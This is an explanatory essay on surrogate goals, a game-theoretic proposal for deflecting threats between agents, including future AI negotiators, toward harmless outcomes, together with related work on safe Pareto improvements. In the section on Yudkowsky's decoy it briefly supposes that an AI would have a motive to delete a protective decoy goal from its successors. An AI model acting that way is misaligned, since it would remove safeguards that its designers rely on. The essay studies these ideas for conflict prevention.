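# Surrogate goals: redirecting threats toward harmless targets

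## Threats and the harm of carrying them out

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten that goal instead of something of real value. The idea belongs to the study of bargaining and conflict, and it addresses the problem of failed threats. The *threatener* is the party who says it will do harm unless it gets something, and the *target* is the party who faces the threat. Sometimes the target refuses and the threatener does the damage anyway, to its own detriment, when the damage can no longer win it anything. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this problem during the Cold War. Proponents of surrogate goals mostly have in mind future AI systems, which may negotiate for people or with one another.

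### What counts as a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. The threatener tells the target to leave a local market, or else it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the target's business. The threatener would pay for these advertisements only because the target dislikes the result, which is what makes the announcement a threat. If the target refuses and the threatener keeps its word, the threatener loses $100, the target's business suffers, and nobody gains.

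A rival who would run the same advertisements anyway, because they bring in customers, is competing with the target rather than threatening it, though the target may suffer just as much. A burglar is not a threatener in this sense either, because he wants the silver for himself and would take it just as readily from an owner who didn't care about it.

Schelling (1980), an economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960, made a very similar distinction. Someone who says he will fight if attacked, or cut his price if a competitor does, is only reporting incentives he already has. The interesting threats are those the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before or after the event. Schelling's examples include bumping a car that fails to yield and calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

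Threats can be hard to distinguish from trade. Once a threat has been made, the two parties are bargaining over what the target will give up to avoid it, and both do better with a deal than without one, as a buyer and a seller do. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes them using a "default option", which is roughly what each party would have done if it were just pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the other party worse off than the default unless it complies.

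Whether a proposal counts as a threat therefore depends on the default, and people can disagree about what that is. *Notes to Coercion*, the endnotes to an article in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a case in which Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee. At least one theorist of coercion accepts that his account makes this offer coercive. On the definition above, Smith is making a threat if he took up television to annoy Jones, but he is selling something if he watches because he enjoys it.

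### A game with two moves

In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) reduces the situation to two decisions. The target first either concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down.

| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes | −R | R |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −T | −C |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

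Here R is the value of the concession, T is the harm to the target if the threat is carried out, and C is the threatener's own loss from carrying it out. Baumann assumes that R is positive and that T is larger than both R and C. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which the threatener demands $1,000 for not pressing a button that would destroy $10,000 of the target's money and cost the threatener $500. In this example, R is 1,000, T is 10,000 and C is 500.

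Suppose first that both sides know all of these numbers. If the target refuses, the threatener loses $500 by pressing the button and nothing by leaving it alone, so it doesn't press. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side's plan is the best one available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. (There is also an equilibrium in a weaker sense, where the target pays because the threatener plans to press the button, but the threatener would drop that plan once the target refused.) So when both sides know the numbers, a threat is empty if the threatener would lose anything by carrying it out, however much it would harm the target.

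Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in March 1959, treated the cost of carrying out a threat as the threatener's central difficulty. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. Because punishing is costly, the threat is inherently implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational (or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was). The first two change what the threatener will do, while the others influence what the victim believes.

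The threat in Baumann's game can work again if the target is uncertain about the threatener's payoff from carrying it out. Baumann replaces the fixed payoff −C with a number θ that the threatener knows and the target doesn't. This number is the threatener's total payoff from execution, including the effect on its reputation and the reactions of third parties. The threatener executes if θ is zero or more and backs down otherwise. The target has only a probability, r, that θ is at least zero. It therefore compares a certain loss of R from conceding with an expected loss of r × T from refusing, and chooses the smaller loss.

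With the button, the dividing line is r = 10%. A target that puts the chance of execution at 30% expects to lose $3,000 by refusing, so it pays the $1,000. A target that puts it at 8% expects to lose $800, so it refuses. If the 8% is accurate, eight out of every hundred such refusals still end with the target losing $10,000, even though neither side has made a mistake.

θ can be positive, even though a threat is by definition something the threatener wouldn't otherwise want to do, because the target's refusal creates a motive to carry it out. Nobody gains from smashing a stranger's window, but a racketeer may well gain from smashing the window of a shopkeeper who has just refused his demand. Schelling had already described this motive, noting that a threatener can point to the long-run value of a fulfilled threat in making its future threats more credible. It is less clear how often reputation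 works in the threatener's favour. Mafiosi may win respect by following through, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a tentative guess that the effects on third parties hurt the threatener more often than they help, since ruthlessness puts off potential partners. If so, r will usually be low, but a low r also leads targets to refuse.

Reputation matters to the target too, because paying once may invite others to make threats. The real cost of conceding to a $1,000 demand could be $3,000, for example. The dividing line then rises from 10% to 30%, so the target will rationally refuse threats with up to a 30% chance of being carried out.

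The threatener is also uncertain, since it rarely knows how the target values the outcomes or what odds the target assigns to them. If q is the chance that the target concedes and r is the chance that the threatener follows through after a refusal, the overall chance that a threat is carried out is p = (1 − q) × r. For example, if three-quarters of targets concede and the threatener follows through on 8% of refusals, p is 2%.

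### Commitments that collide

Private information isn't needed for threats to end badly. Parties can also bind themselves, and they can do so too early.

A threatener benefits from a binding commitment because, if it makes execution certain and shows the target that it has, the target must choose between losing R and losing T, and gives in. Schelling described several ways to make such a commitment, such as staking one's reputation in public, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. He noted that the more certain a threat is to be carried out if the target refuses, the less likely anyone is to have to carry it out.

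The target can also commit in advance. If it has bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows this, the threat is pointless. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and needs the other to find out in time. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, and in which the parties bargain by letter. An offer binds its sender on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer may commit to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller, who hasn't received the letter, commits to accept no less than $19,000, which rules out a sale that would have suited both.

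With threats the result is worse than a lost sale, because the threatener has committed itself to doing harm. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed but has not yet been carried out, both sides would like to undo the commitment, because it no longer serves a purpose and is the only thing still pushing the threatener to act. But they may fail to undo it, because different ways of doing so lead to different outcomes and the two sides disagree about which they want. However, he added that the danger of both sides committing at once discourages people from committing in the first place.

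How much it discourages them depends on the costs. In the button example, a threatener might bind itself to press the button after any refusal, without checking whether the target has bound itself to refuse. It gains $1,000 when the target pays and loses $500 when the target doesn't, so it profits on average if more than a third of targets pay. It could therefore be refused more than half the time, destroy $10,000 with each refusal, and still make a profit. If the target is certain to retaliate with its own button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's, the threatener needs about 71% of targets to pay just to break even. Such retaliation makes blind commitment much less attractive, but it also raises the total loss from an executed threat from $10,500 to $13,500.

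In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni restates the problem of the crossed letters for AI systems. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. Two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of some contested resource, and it takes time for either to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they see each other's, and together they demand more than the whole resource. DiGiovanni argues that an AI may be unwilling to avoid this clash by making its commitment conditional, so that it demands 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment. If the other side can see that the AI will back down when demands clash, the other side has a reason to demand a lot.

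Even highly capable agents may end up carrying out threats. A footnote to the essay *Research priorities for preventing threats* lays out the reasoning for the opposite view. A threatener that can predict the target perfectly either foresees a concession and never has to carry out the threat, or foresees a refusal and never makes it. But a reader points out in a comment below the essay that the threatener can choose not to predict the target's response. It commits to threatening whatever kind of target it faces, and the commitment is credible because it hasn't checked. A target can likewise choose not to predict what the threatener will do. The comment seems right to me, even for highly capable agents, because perfect prediction prevents threats from being carried out only if someone uses the prediction before committing, and whoever does so gives up the advantage of moving first.

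### Two ways to lose

A target's expected loss from a threat is q × R from conceding plus p × T from suffering the execution. A concession transfers resources (here $1,000) from the target to the threatener, while execution leaves both worse off. The two sides therefore have opposed interests over concessions but a shared interest in avoiding execution, as long as avoiding it doesn't change who gets what.

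Execution is not obviously a larger loss than giving in. In the game with private information, a target that knows the true odds refuses only when r × T is less than R, so on average it loses less by refusing than it would have by giving in. Execution can be the bigger worry only if this reasoning fails, for example because the target misjudged r, committed to refusing before it knew what threat it faced, or didn't fully count harm that falls largely on others.

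All of these errors do more harm when threats are larger. A target should give in once the chance of execution reaches R divided by T, so a threatener who can multiply the harm by a thousand needs only a thousandth of the credibility. Schelling remarked that a threat is too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Threateners therefore have some reason to choose enormous harms. Most of these threats might succeed or be dropped, but the few that were carried out would be disasters.

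The harm of carrying out threats is why surrogate goals attract people who work on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, classes threats among the "agential" s-risks, which arise when an agent sets out to do harm, and treats carrying them out as the worst case. Most harmful activities cause suffering as a side effect, usually in limited amounts, but a threatener picks an outcome because the target finds it terrible. Baumann suggests that if a powerful AI system has learned to care about what humans care about, another system trying to extort it might threaten whatever violates human preferences most effectively, such as killing people.

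It is unclear how likely such harm is. *Research priorities for preventing threats* ranks threats among the most plausible ways s-risks could occur, but also raises the question of whether serious threats might be too unlikely to deserve attention. Extortion is fairly rare today, plausibly because it is illegal, but nobody knows whether effective punishment would survive among agents much more powerful than today's courts. The argument for caring about threats being carried out rests on the size of the possible harm and includes no estimate of its probability.

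Surrogate goals address only the harm of carrying out threats. Baumann acknowledges that a target with a surrogate goal may still hand over resources when threatened, and that these resources may make a malicious agent more powerful.

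## How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

A threatener chooses what to threaten based on what the target cares about. The damage is only a means of extracting a concession, so any kind of damage works equally well if it puts the same pressure on the target. A surrogate goal gives the target something else to care about, which the threatener can threaten instead.

Baumann illustrates this with an agent that wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, which exposes it to threats like "pay me or I'll kill you". The agent makes itself care strongly that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm, which didn't matter to it before. A threatener can now say "pay me or I'll make the sphere", and the agent will take this as seriously as a threat to its life.

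### The five steps

1. The target changes its utility function, which is the rule by which it ranks outcomes, from U to U + V. U covers everything it cared about before, or its original goal. V is a heavy penalty on some outcome that makes no difference to U, such as the existence of the sphere, and preventing that outcome is the surrogate goal.
2. The threatener learns of the change and believes it.
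3. The threatener makes a *surrogate threat* (the sphere) where it would otherwise have made a *default threat* (death).
4. The target concedes or refuses just as it would have done if it had faced the default threat.
5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the world contains one more platinum sphere. The target is worse off by V and no worse off by U.

The target adds V to its old goals and gives up none of them. If the threatener never hears of the change, or takes it for a bluff, it will go on making death threats and the target will go on responding to them as before. Baumann points out that the result is then no worse than if the target had done nothing. (Convincing the threatener is a difficult problem in its own right.)

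The threatener switches only if the surrogate threat serves it at least as well, which is hard to judge when one threat is to make a platinum sphere and the other is to commit murder. Making the sphere might be more attractive because death threats are illegal, or less attractive because platinum is scarce. The comparison is easier when both threats involve money. In the advertising case from Oesterheld and colleagues, the business owner can tell the AI agent negotiating for the business to care about the threatener burning $100 exactly as much as about the threatener spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead. It has the same chance of winning the market, and carrying out the threat would cost it the same amount but would not harm the business.

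In this version only the agent has the surrogate goal, so the owner's feelings about burnt money never change. That removes one practical obstacle, since Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change what they care about. But he says a society might instil a fairly arbitrary goal in its next generation. He also tentatively suggests that outrage at the burning of flags or holy books could already work as a surrogate for the success of a country or religion.

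If the two threats are exactly equal, the threatener has no reason to prefer either one, so it might go on threatening the original goal, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. The agent could give in to default threats slightly less often, but if a threatener then overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the agent will handle an ordinary threat differently from how its owner wanted. The other remedy is to make the surrogate threat slightly more attractive. How much more attractive it is depends on the weight of V.

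### A worked example

A numerical example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose the concession is worth R = 40, a default threat does harm T = 100 if carried out, and the threatener loses C = 10 by carrying out a threat. The target concedes with probability q = 0.7, and the threatener carries out a refused threat with probability r = 0.5. The threat is therefore carried out with probability p = (1 − q)r = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

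Without a surrogate goal, the target expects to lose 0.7 × 40 = 28 through concessions and 0.15 × 100 = 15 through threats that are carried out, for a total of 43. The threatener expects to gain 28 from concessions and lose 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 by carrying out threats, for a net gain of 26.5.

Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal. Bringing about the surrogate outcome also leaves the threatener 10 worse off, and the modified target dislikes that outcome by 100.

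| What happens | Threatener | Target, default threat | Target, surrogate threat, judged by U | Target, surrogate threat, judged by U + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target concedes | +40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −10 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected result | +26.5 | −43 | −28 | −43 |

The expected loss, measured by the original goal, falls from 43 to 28. The reduction of 15, or p × T, is the part of the loss that came from executed threats. The threatener expects 26.5 with or without the surrogate goal.

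The modified target, however, still expects to lose 43, because it now considers the surrogate outcome as bad as the old one. That is why it responds to surrogate threats as it did to the original ones. If a target only said it cared about the surrogate outcome and still judged everything by U, it would refuse every surrogate threat, since conceding would lose it 40 and refusing would lose it nothing. The threatener would never collect anything and would lose an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 on each surrogate threat. Once it noticed, it would go back to the default threat, from which it expects 26.5. The target therefore saves 15, as measured by U, only if it really does consider the surrogate outcome as bad as the old one.

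The decision to adopt the surrogate goal therefore has to come from someone who still judges by U, either the owner of an AI agent or the agent itself before the change. That party compares 43 with 28 and favors adopting the goal.

With these numbers, the target loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average by refusing and 40 by conceding, so its refusals must be mistakes or the result of an earlier commitment. A surrogate goal corrects neither, so the modified target refuses just as often as before. But its refusals no longer cause any loss as measured by the original goal.

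The benefit therefore depends on how often threats fail. If the target conceded 95% of the time, p would be 2.5% and the surrogate goal would reduce the expected loss only from 40.5 to 38. If it conceded 20% of the time, p would be 40% and the expected loss would fall from 48 to 8. The benefit is also proportional to T. If the threatened harm were a hundred times larger and q, r and R stayed the same, the surrogate goal would reduce the expected loss by 1,500, while the expected loss from concessions would remain 28.

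Redirecting a threat depends on how the target responds to threats, and changing its goals is only one way to get the right response. DiGiovanni describes a more general requirement called *concession equivalence*. In the simplest case, a target meets it if it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be just as bad for the threatener to carry out. An agent could commit to such a policy without changing its preferences. Baumann notes that an agent following updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance instead of the best act at each moment, could behave as if it had the goal U + V whenever that policy served U best.

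### What the target still loses

In the example, about two-thirds of the expected loss remains because the target still concedes 70% of the time. A surrogate goal doesn't make the target more resistant, and it isn't meant to, since the threatener would have no reason to switch to surrogate threats if they worked less well. It also doesn't make threats rarer, because the threatener expects to gain as much from each threat as before.

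A surrogate goal also can't protect anything the threatener wants for itself. In the advertising case, the threatener wants the local market. The target can redirect the harm the threatener uses as pressure, but it can't persuade the threatener to accept a worthless substitute for the market. Surrogate goals also don't help against burglars or ordinary competitors, who gain from the harmful act itself and have no use for a harmless one.

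Many real cases probably lie between a pure threat and ordinary competition. Suppose the hostile advertisements cost the threatener $100 but also bring in $60 of new business. Carrying out the default threat then costs a net $40, while burning $100 costs the full $100, so the threatener will prefer the advertisements even if the target fears both equally. A surrogate that cost the threatener $40 would make the two threats equally attractive again, but to choose it the target would have to know how much the threatener gains from the advertisements.

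Some waste remains even when the switch works perfectly. A threatener who carries out a surrogate threat still loses 10 in the worked example and $100 in the advertising case. In the worked example, the total loss from carrying out one threat falls from 110 to 10.

### Compared with refusing every threat

A target could instead commit never to concede. If the commitment works as intended, the target loses nothing, which is better under the original goal than losing 28.

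The difficulty is that the threatener loses the 26.5 it would otherwise have expected. Baumann calls a change *threatener-hostile* if it makes threats against the target less attractive, *threatener-friendly* if it makes them more attractive, and *threatener-neutral* if it does neither. A commitment never to concede is threatener-hostile, so threateners have a reason to punish targets that make one, to deter others. The punishment would fall on the original goal, because a target still deciding whether to change has no other goal that threateners could use to deter it. A threatener-neutral surrogate goal gives threateners no such reason to punish.

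In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain why someone who can make commitments when the other side can't might still consider the other side's interests when choosing one. The other side may already be disposed to resist moves that clearly leave it worse off, as many people are because of their sense of fairness and their instinct for retaliation. It may also want a reputation for resisting coercion. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect that a reputation for going along with changes that harm nobody would usually be an asset, though they offer no evidence about how often real threateners reason this way.

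The weight of this argument depends on how many threateners would persist against a target that never concedes. In the worked example, such a target loses 50 on average from each threat that still arrives. If fewer than 56% of the original threats still arrive, it loses less than the 28 it would lose with a surrogate goal. If threateners want to make an example of the target and always follow through, it loses 100 per threat and the threshold drops to 28%. If the threatened harm is also ten times larger, the threshold falls below 3%. A policy of refusal therefore looks attractive against ordinary extortion, where the harm is limited and most threateners would give up. It looks much worse when a single executed threat would be a catastrophe, because threateners still target the original goal.

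Baumann doesn't think the danger of punishment rules out refusing to give in, which he says might be valuable. A target could also combine refusal with a surrogate goal, and he suggests adopting the surrogate goal first. If a threatener later wants to punish the target for becoming more stubborn, the punishment should then fall on the surrogate goal too.

A change that favors threateners would avoid punishment even more reliably, but it would also make extortion more rewarding and so help extortionists gain resources. Since threats destroy more value than they create, most agents should expect to lose from this.

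### Why both sides can accept it

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer define a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change to a game that is certain to leave nobody worse off, so nobody has to estimate how the original game would have gone. In their model, players let representatives whose judgment they trust play the game for them, and may give them new instructions about which options to consider and what to value. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the definition to any change in the players' strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

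The table above shows that a surrogate goal meets this definition. In every row, the target does at least as well by its original goal as it would without the surrogate, and the threatener does equally well. This holds for any values of q and r, provided the change itself doesn't alter them. A party can therefore see that it won't be worse off even if it can't put any probabilities on the other side's behaviour.

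However, a threatener that gains nothing by switching has no reason to cooperate, which is why DiGiovanni describes a surrogate goal as an approximate safe Pareto improvement. The target becomes as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to a default threat that the threatener would lose slightly more by executing. If the threatener loses 9.9 instead of 10 by executing the surrogate threat, its expected payoff rises from 26.5 to 26.515, so it switches. The improvement is only approximate because the threatener might also raise its demand very slightly, since it now loses less if the target refuses.

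The target can do all of this without the threatener's agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement *unilateral* if only one player has to give its representative new instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource and must each choose between two projects. They do better if they choose the same project, but their owners disagree about which. The first robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both of them down. The first owner can forbid its robot to steal and have it value the possible outcomes as though the stealing and guarding were still going on. The second robot then no longer needs to stand guard, and the two settle on projects as they would have before. The first robot bargains over payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 4, while its owner receives 3, 3, 2 and 5. The second owner gains 1 in every case. Like the first robot,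 the modified target in the threat example bargains over payoffs that differ from the real ones, acting as if 100 were at stake when, by the original goal, nothing is.

#### No agreement on a fair split

The two sides could also avoid executed threats by settling. In the worked example, the target could offer a fixed payment to be left alone, and any payment between 26.5 and 43 would leave both better off on average than going through with the threat. But they would have to agree on a payment in that range. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the target would also have to judge what the threatener would otherwise have done.

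They may not even agree that a range exists. Suppose the target believes that r is only 10%, so it plans to refuse and expects to lose 10. The threatener still expects the target to concede 70% of the time and expects to gain 26.5. The target will pay at most 10 and the threatener won't accept less than 26.5, so there is no deal. A surrogate goal can still work because neither has to persuade the other. The target thinks it has removed an expected loss of 10, and the threatener thinks it has kept its expected gain of 26.5.

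*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows the same obstacle in the game of Chicken. If one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both dare they get −9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average, but a player who expects the other to swerve expects to get 5, so it will refuse the coin toss. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help, because each has an incentive to claim it will dare.

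Their solution is a binding agreement that moves every payoff halfway towards 5. The 5 stays the same, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3, and −9 becomes −2. (In their version, one player has an extra option that is too bad for it ever to choose but gives the other player 8. The agreement uses this option, together with side payments, to produce most of the improvements.) Since the payoffs keep their order and relative spacing, every reason a player had for daring or swerving still applies. A player who is confident of getting 5 loses nothing by signing, and if both players were overconfident, they lose 2 each instead of 9.

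This argument assumes that people or AI systems will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the objection that labels and context can matter, as in Schelling's work on focal points, where people coordinate on an option because it stands out. They reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the game's description, so games that differ in such context would not be equivalent. That keeps the theory consistent, but it leaves open whether a particular agent will treat burnt money and hostile advertisements as equivalent, and whoever gives an agent a surrogate goal has to build it to do so.

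The two sides may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. In the worked example, a threatener would prefer a surrogate threat that lowers its payoff by 2 when executed to one that lowers it by 10, because its expected payoff would be 27.7 instead of 26.5 with q and r unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In many bargaining games every such option removes the worst outcome, so even the player who accepts the other's choice benefits. A target of threats has less room to be this accommodating, because reducing the threatener's loss from executing the surrogate threat also makes threatening more profitable, and may attract threateners who would otherwise have left the target alone.

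## Where the idea came from and how it was reformulated

Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tobias Baumann heard about the idea from him in conversation and published the first account of it in 2017, in the blog post that gave surrogate goals their name. These dates come from the Center's list of research on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann also credits Oesterheld in his acknowledgements. The post was a runner-up for the AI alignment prize, and the Center put it on its own blog in February 2018. Baumann followed it in 2018 with *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, which discusses the problem that neither side may know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is, and in 2019 with two more posts.

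The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a very similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page he last updated in December 2017. An earlier version of the Center on Long-Term Risk page credited him with having "independently proposed" a similar idea. The current version uses "independently considered", which is more accurate because he presented the idea as one that fails. Nobody has published the 2016 work, so the claim that Oesterheld came first rests on what he and his colleagues remember. Baumann replies to Yudkowsky's page in his post on the Center's site, so he had seen it by then.

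### A decoy for a reversed AI

Yudkowsky's concern was broader than threats. He calls an AI a *hyperexistential risk* if it would produce an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, and he argues that designers should stay far from any design that a small error could turn into such a risk. An AI that contains an exact description of what people value is dangerous in this way because that description also identifies what they would find most terrible. If a cosmic ray flips one bit in a badly designed system and reverses the sign of its utility function, an AI built to maximize U will maximize −U instead. An extortionist can also use the description to find the most effective threat.

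The obvious fix is to add a decoy. Yudkowsky imagines telling the AI that the worst possible outcome is someone writing a particular long number on a piece of paper. The number is a digital fingerprint of the word "Nopenopenope", plus 17. In the notation used above, the AI then maximizes U + V, where V is the penalty for the paper. If the sign of U + V flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the number.

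Baumann's platinum sphere would protect against extortion but not necessarily against a flipped sign. A threatener loses something by carrying out a threat, so it has no reason to do more harm than it needs to, whereas a reversed AI does as much harm as it can. Suppose a reversed AI can turn each tonne of matter either into suffering that U scores at −1 or into paper that V scores at −2. It will choose paper. But if V penalizes only the first sheet, even by a million, the AI will write one sheet and turn everything else into suffering. To prevent this, each additional sheet must add a penalty that outweighs any suffering the same matter could have produced. A target that only wants to deflect threats doesn't need a surrogate worse than everything else, and has a reason to avoid one, because it would give threateners more leverage.

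Baumann connects surrogate goals to a question from Robert Miles, who asked whether any utility function gives good outcomes when maximized without giving bad outcomes when minimized. A surrogate goal is one possible answer. Baumann also likes a simpler answer from Stuart Armstrong, which is to choose two excellent outcomes, score the first at 1 and the second at −1, and score everything else at 0. An AI that maximizes this function aims for the first outcome, and one that minimizes it aims for the second. Armstrong's answer depends on assumptions about which combinations of outcomes the AI can bring about. An obvious weakness is that an AI that can reach neither outcome is indifferent between a mediocre world and a dreadful one.

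Yudkowsky rejected the decoy because the AI would have a motive to delete it from its successors. He preferred not to describe complete human values to an early AI, especially the outcomes people consider worse than death. People labelling its training examples could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label. An AI with reversed goals would then be much less likely to seek the worse outcomes, although Yudkowsky warns that a simple error might still lead it to identify them.

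A commenter on Arbital, the site that hosted Yudkowsky's page, pointed out that if an AI built without the distinction ever had to choose between a catastrophe that killed everyone and one that was worse than death, it wouldn't care which it got. Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain. A decoy avoids both problems because it leaves U complete.

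### Representatives in the 2020 agenda

Clifton (2020) included surrogate goals in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems. Section 4.2, which draws on notes by Oesterheld, presents them as one of several ways for rational agents to bargain peacefully.

In a footnote to the version that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted in instalments, Clifton mentions a forerunner, Raub's 1990 proposal of "preference adaptation", in which players change their preferences so that everyone does better. Raub applied it to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once. In that game each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who came to dislike betrayal would cooperate. Raub's players change their preferences in order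 to act differently, whereas the target of a threat adopts a surrogate goal so that it can keep acting as before with less at stake.

In Clifton's model, the threatener decides whether to commit to a threat and the target decides whether to commit to giving in. The outcome is stable if the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, or if the target refuses to give in and the threatener makes no threat. The problem is that each side may play for the outcome it prefers, in which case the threatener makes a threat and the target refuses.

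The target, or a representative acting for it, can prevent the harm by adopting a surrogate goal that is slightly easier to threaten. Threatening the surrogate is then never worse for the threatener and is sometimes better, so a rational threatener won't threaten the original goal. This assumes that the representative is as likely to give in as the target would have been, which Clifton lists among the problems to solve. The model also assumes that the threatener will carry out its threats, which Clifton acknowledges is a simplification.

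The threatener also has to believe that the target has the surrogate goal. Clifton expects that others won't easily be able to tell what goals an advanced AI system has, so the system would have to demonstrate them through its actions, which could interfere with its real goals. For instance, an agent could prove that it hates platinum spheres by spending a fortune on destroying them, but then it couldn't spend that money on its real goals. Clifton suggests that a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help. The target could prove that it has the surrogate goal while concealing how it would respond to a threat, so that threateners couldn't pick out the targets most likely to give in.

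Clifton also suggests in passing that the target wouldn't have to acquire a surrogate goal, because it could commit to acting as if it had one whenever somebody threatened it. This suggestion became important later.

Clifton and the Center both refer readers to a 2019 interview with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on the podcast of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. Clifton cites it for its discussion of surrogate goals and related mechanisms. Christiano later contributed to the Center's 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

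### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer built their theory around representatives. They presented a short version at a conference in 2021 and published the full paper in a journal in 2022. Their main example, the Demand Game, has two rival countries instead of a threatener and a target. Aliceland and Bobbesia both want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army.

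If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. If both have armies and both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. Each country is therefore better off with an army whatever the other does, so by default both will raise one.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. But even experts may both demand the desert, because each would rather the other side gave way. The parliaments can prevent the resulting war without telling the commissions whether to demand the desert. They forbid the commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash between unarmed claimants as if it were a war. If each country sends only its leader to claim the desert, no war follows and each country actually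 gets 1, but the commissions must value this outcome at −3.

| What the commissions choose | Default game, with armies | New game, as the commissions value it | New game, what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

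The commissions face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that they should make the same choices. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, the two leaders now make rival claims to the desert, and each country is 4 better off. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time. The demands would then clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to believe these odds, because the new instructions leave neither country worse off in any row of the table.

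Disarming alone wouldn't have this property. If the commissions valued an unarmed clash at its true worth of 1, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that had been confident of getting 2 because its rival would back down would lose from the change and probably reject it. If the commissions instead value the clash at −3, demanding the desert stays as risky as before, so neither side gives up any bargaining power.

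Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Bobbesia could also cheat more subtly by disarming but letting its commission keep Bobbesia's true values. That commission would always demand the desert. Aliceland's commission, foreseeing this, would not demand it, to avoid what it regards as a loss of 3, and Bobbesia would get 2 while Aliceland got nothing.

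DiGiovanni describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides, with the unarmed clash in the role of the platinum sphere. But in this version the parliaments don't have to change their own values, because the false value of −3 exists only in their instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the false value could even be part of a pay scheme, under which a commission would lose as much money for an unarmed clash as for a war. The approach also applies to conflicts in which nobody makes a threat.

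However, each side has to believe that the other's representative will act on the false values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this seems to require a great deal of insight into how the representative makes decisions. That may sometimes be possible with software, but it seems out of reach when people with a stake in the outcome make the decision in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that others can check afterwards.

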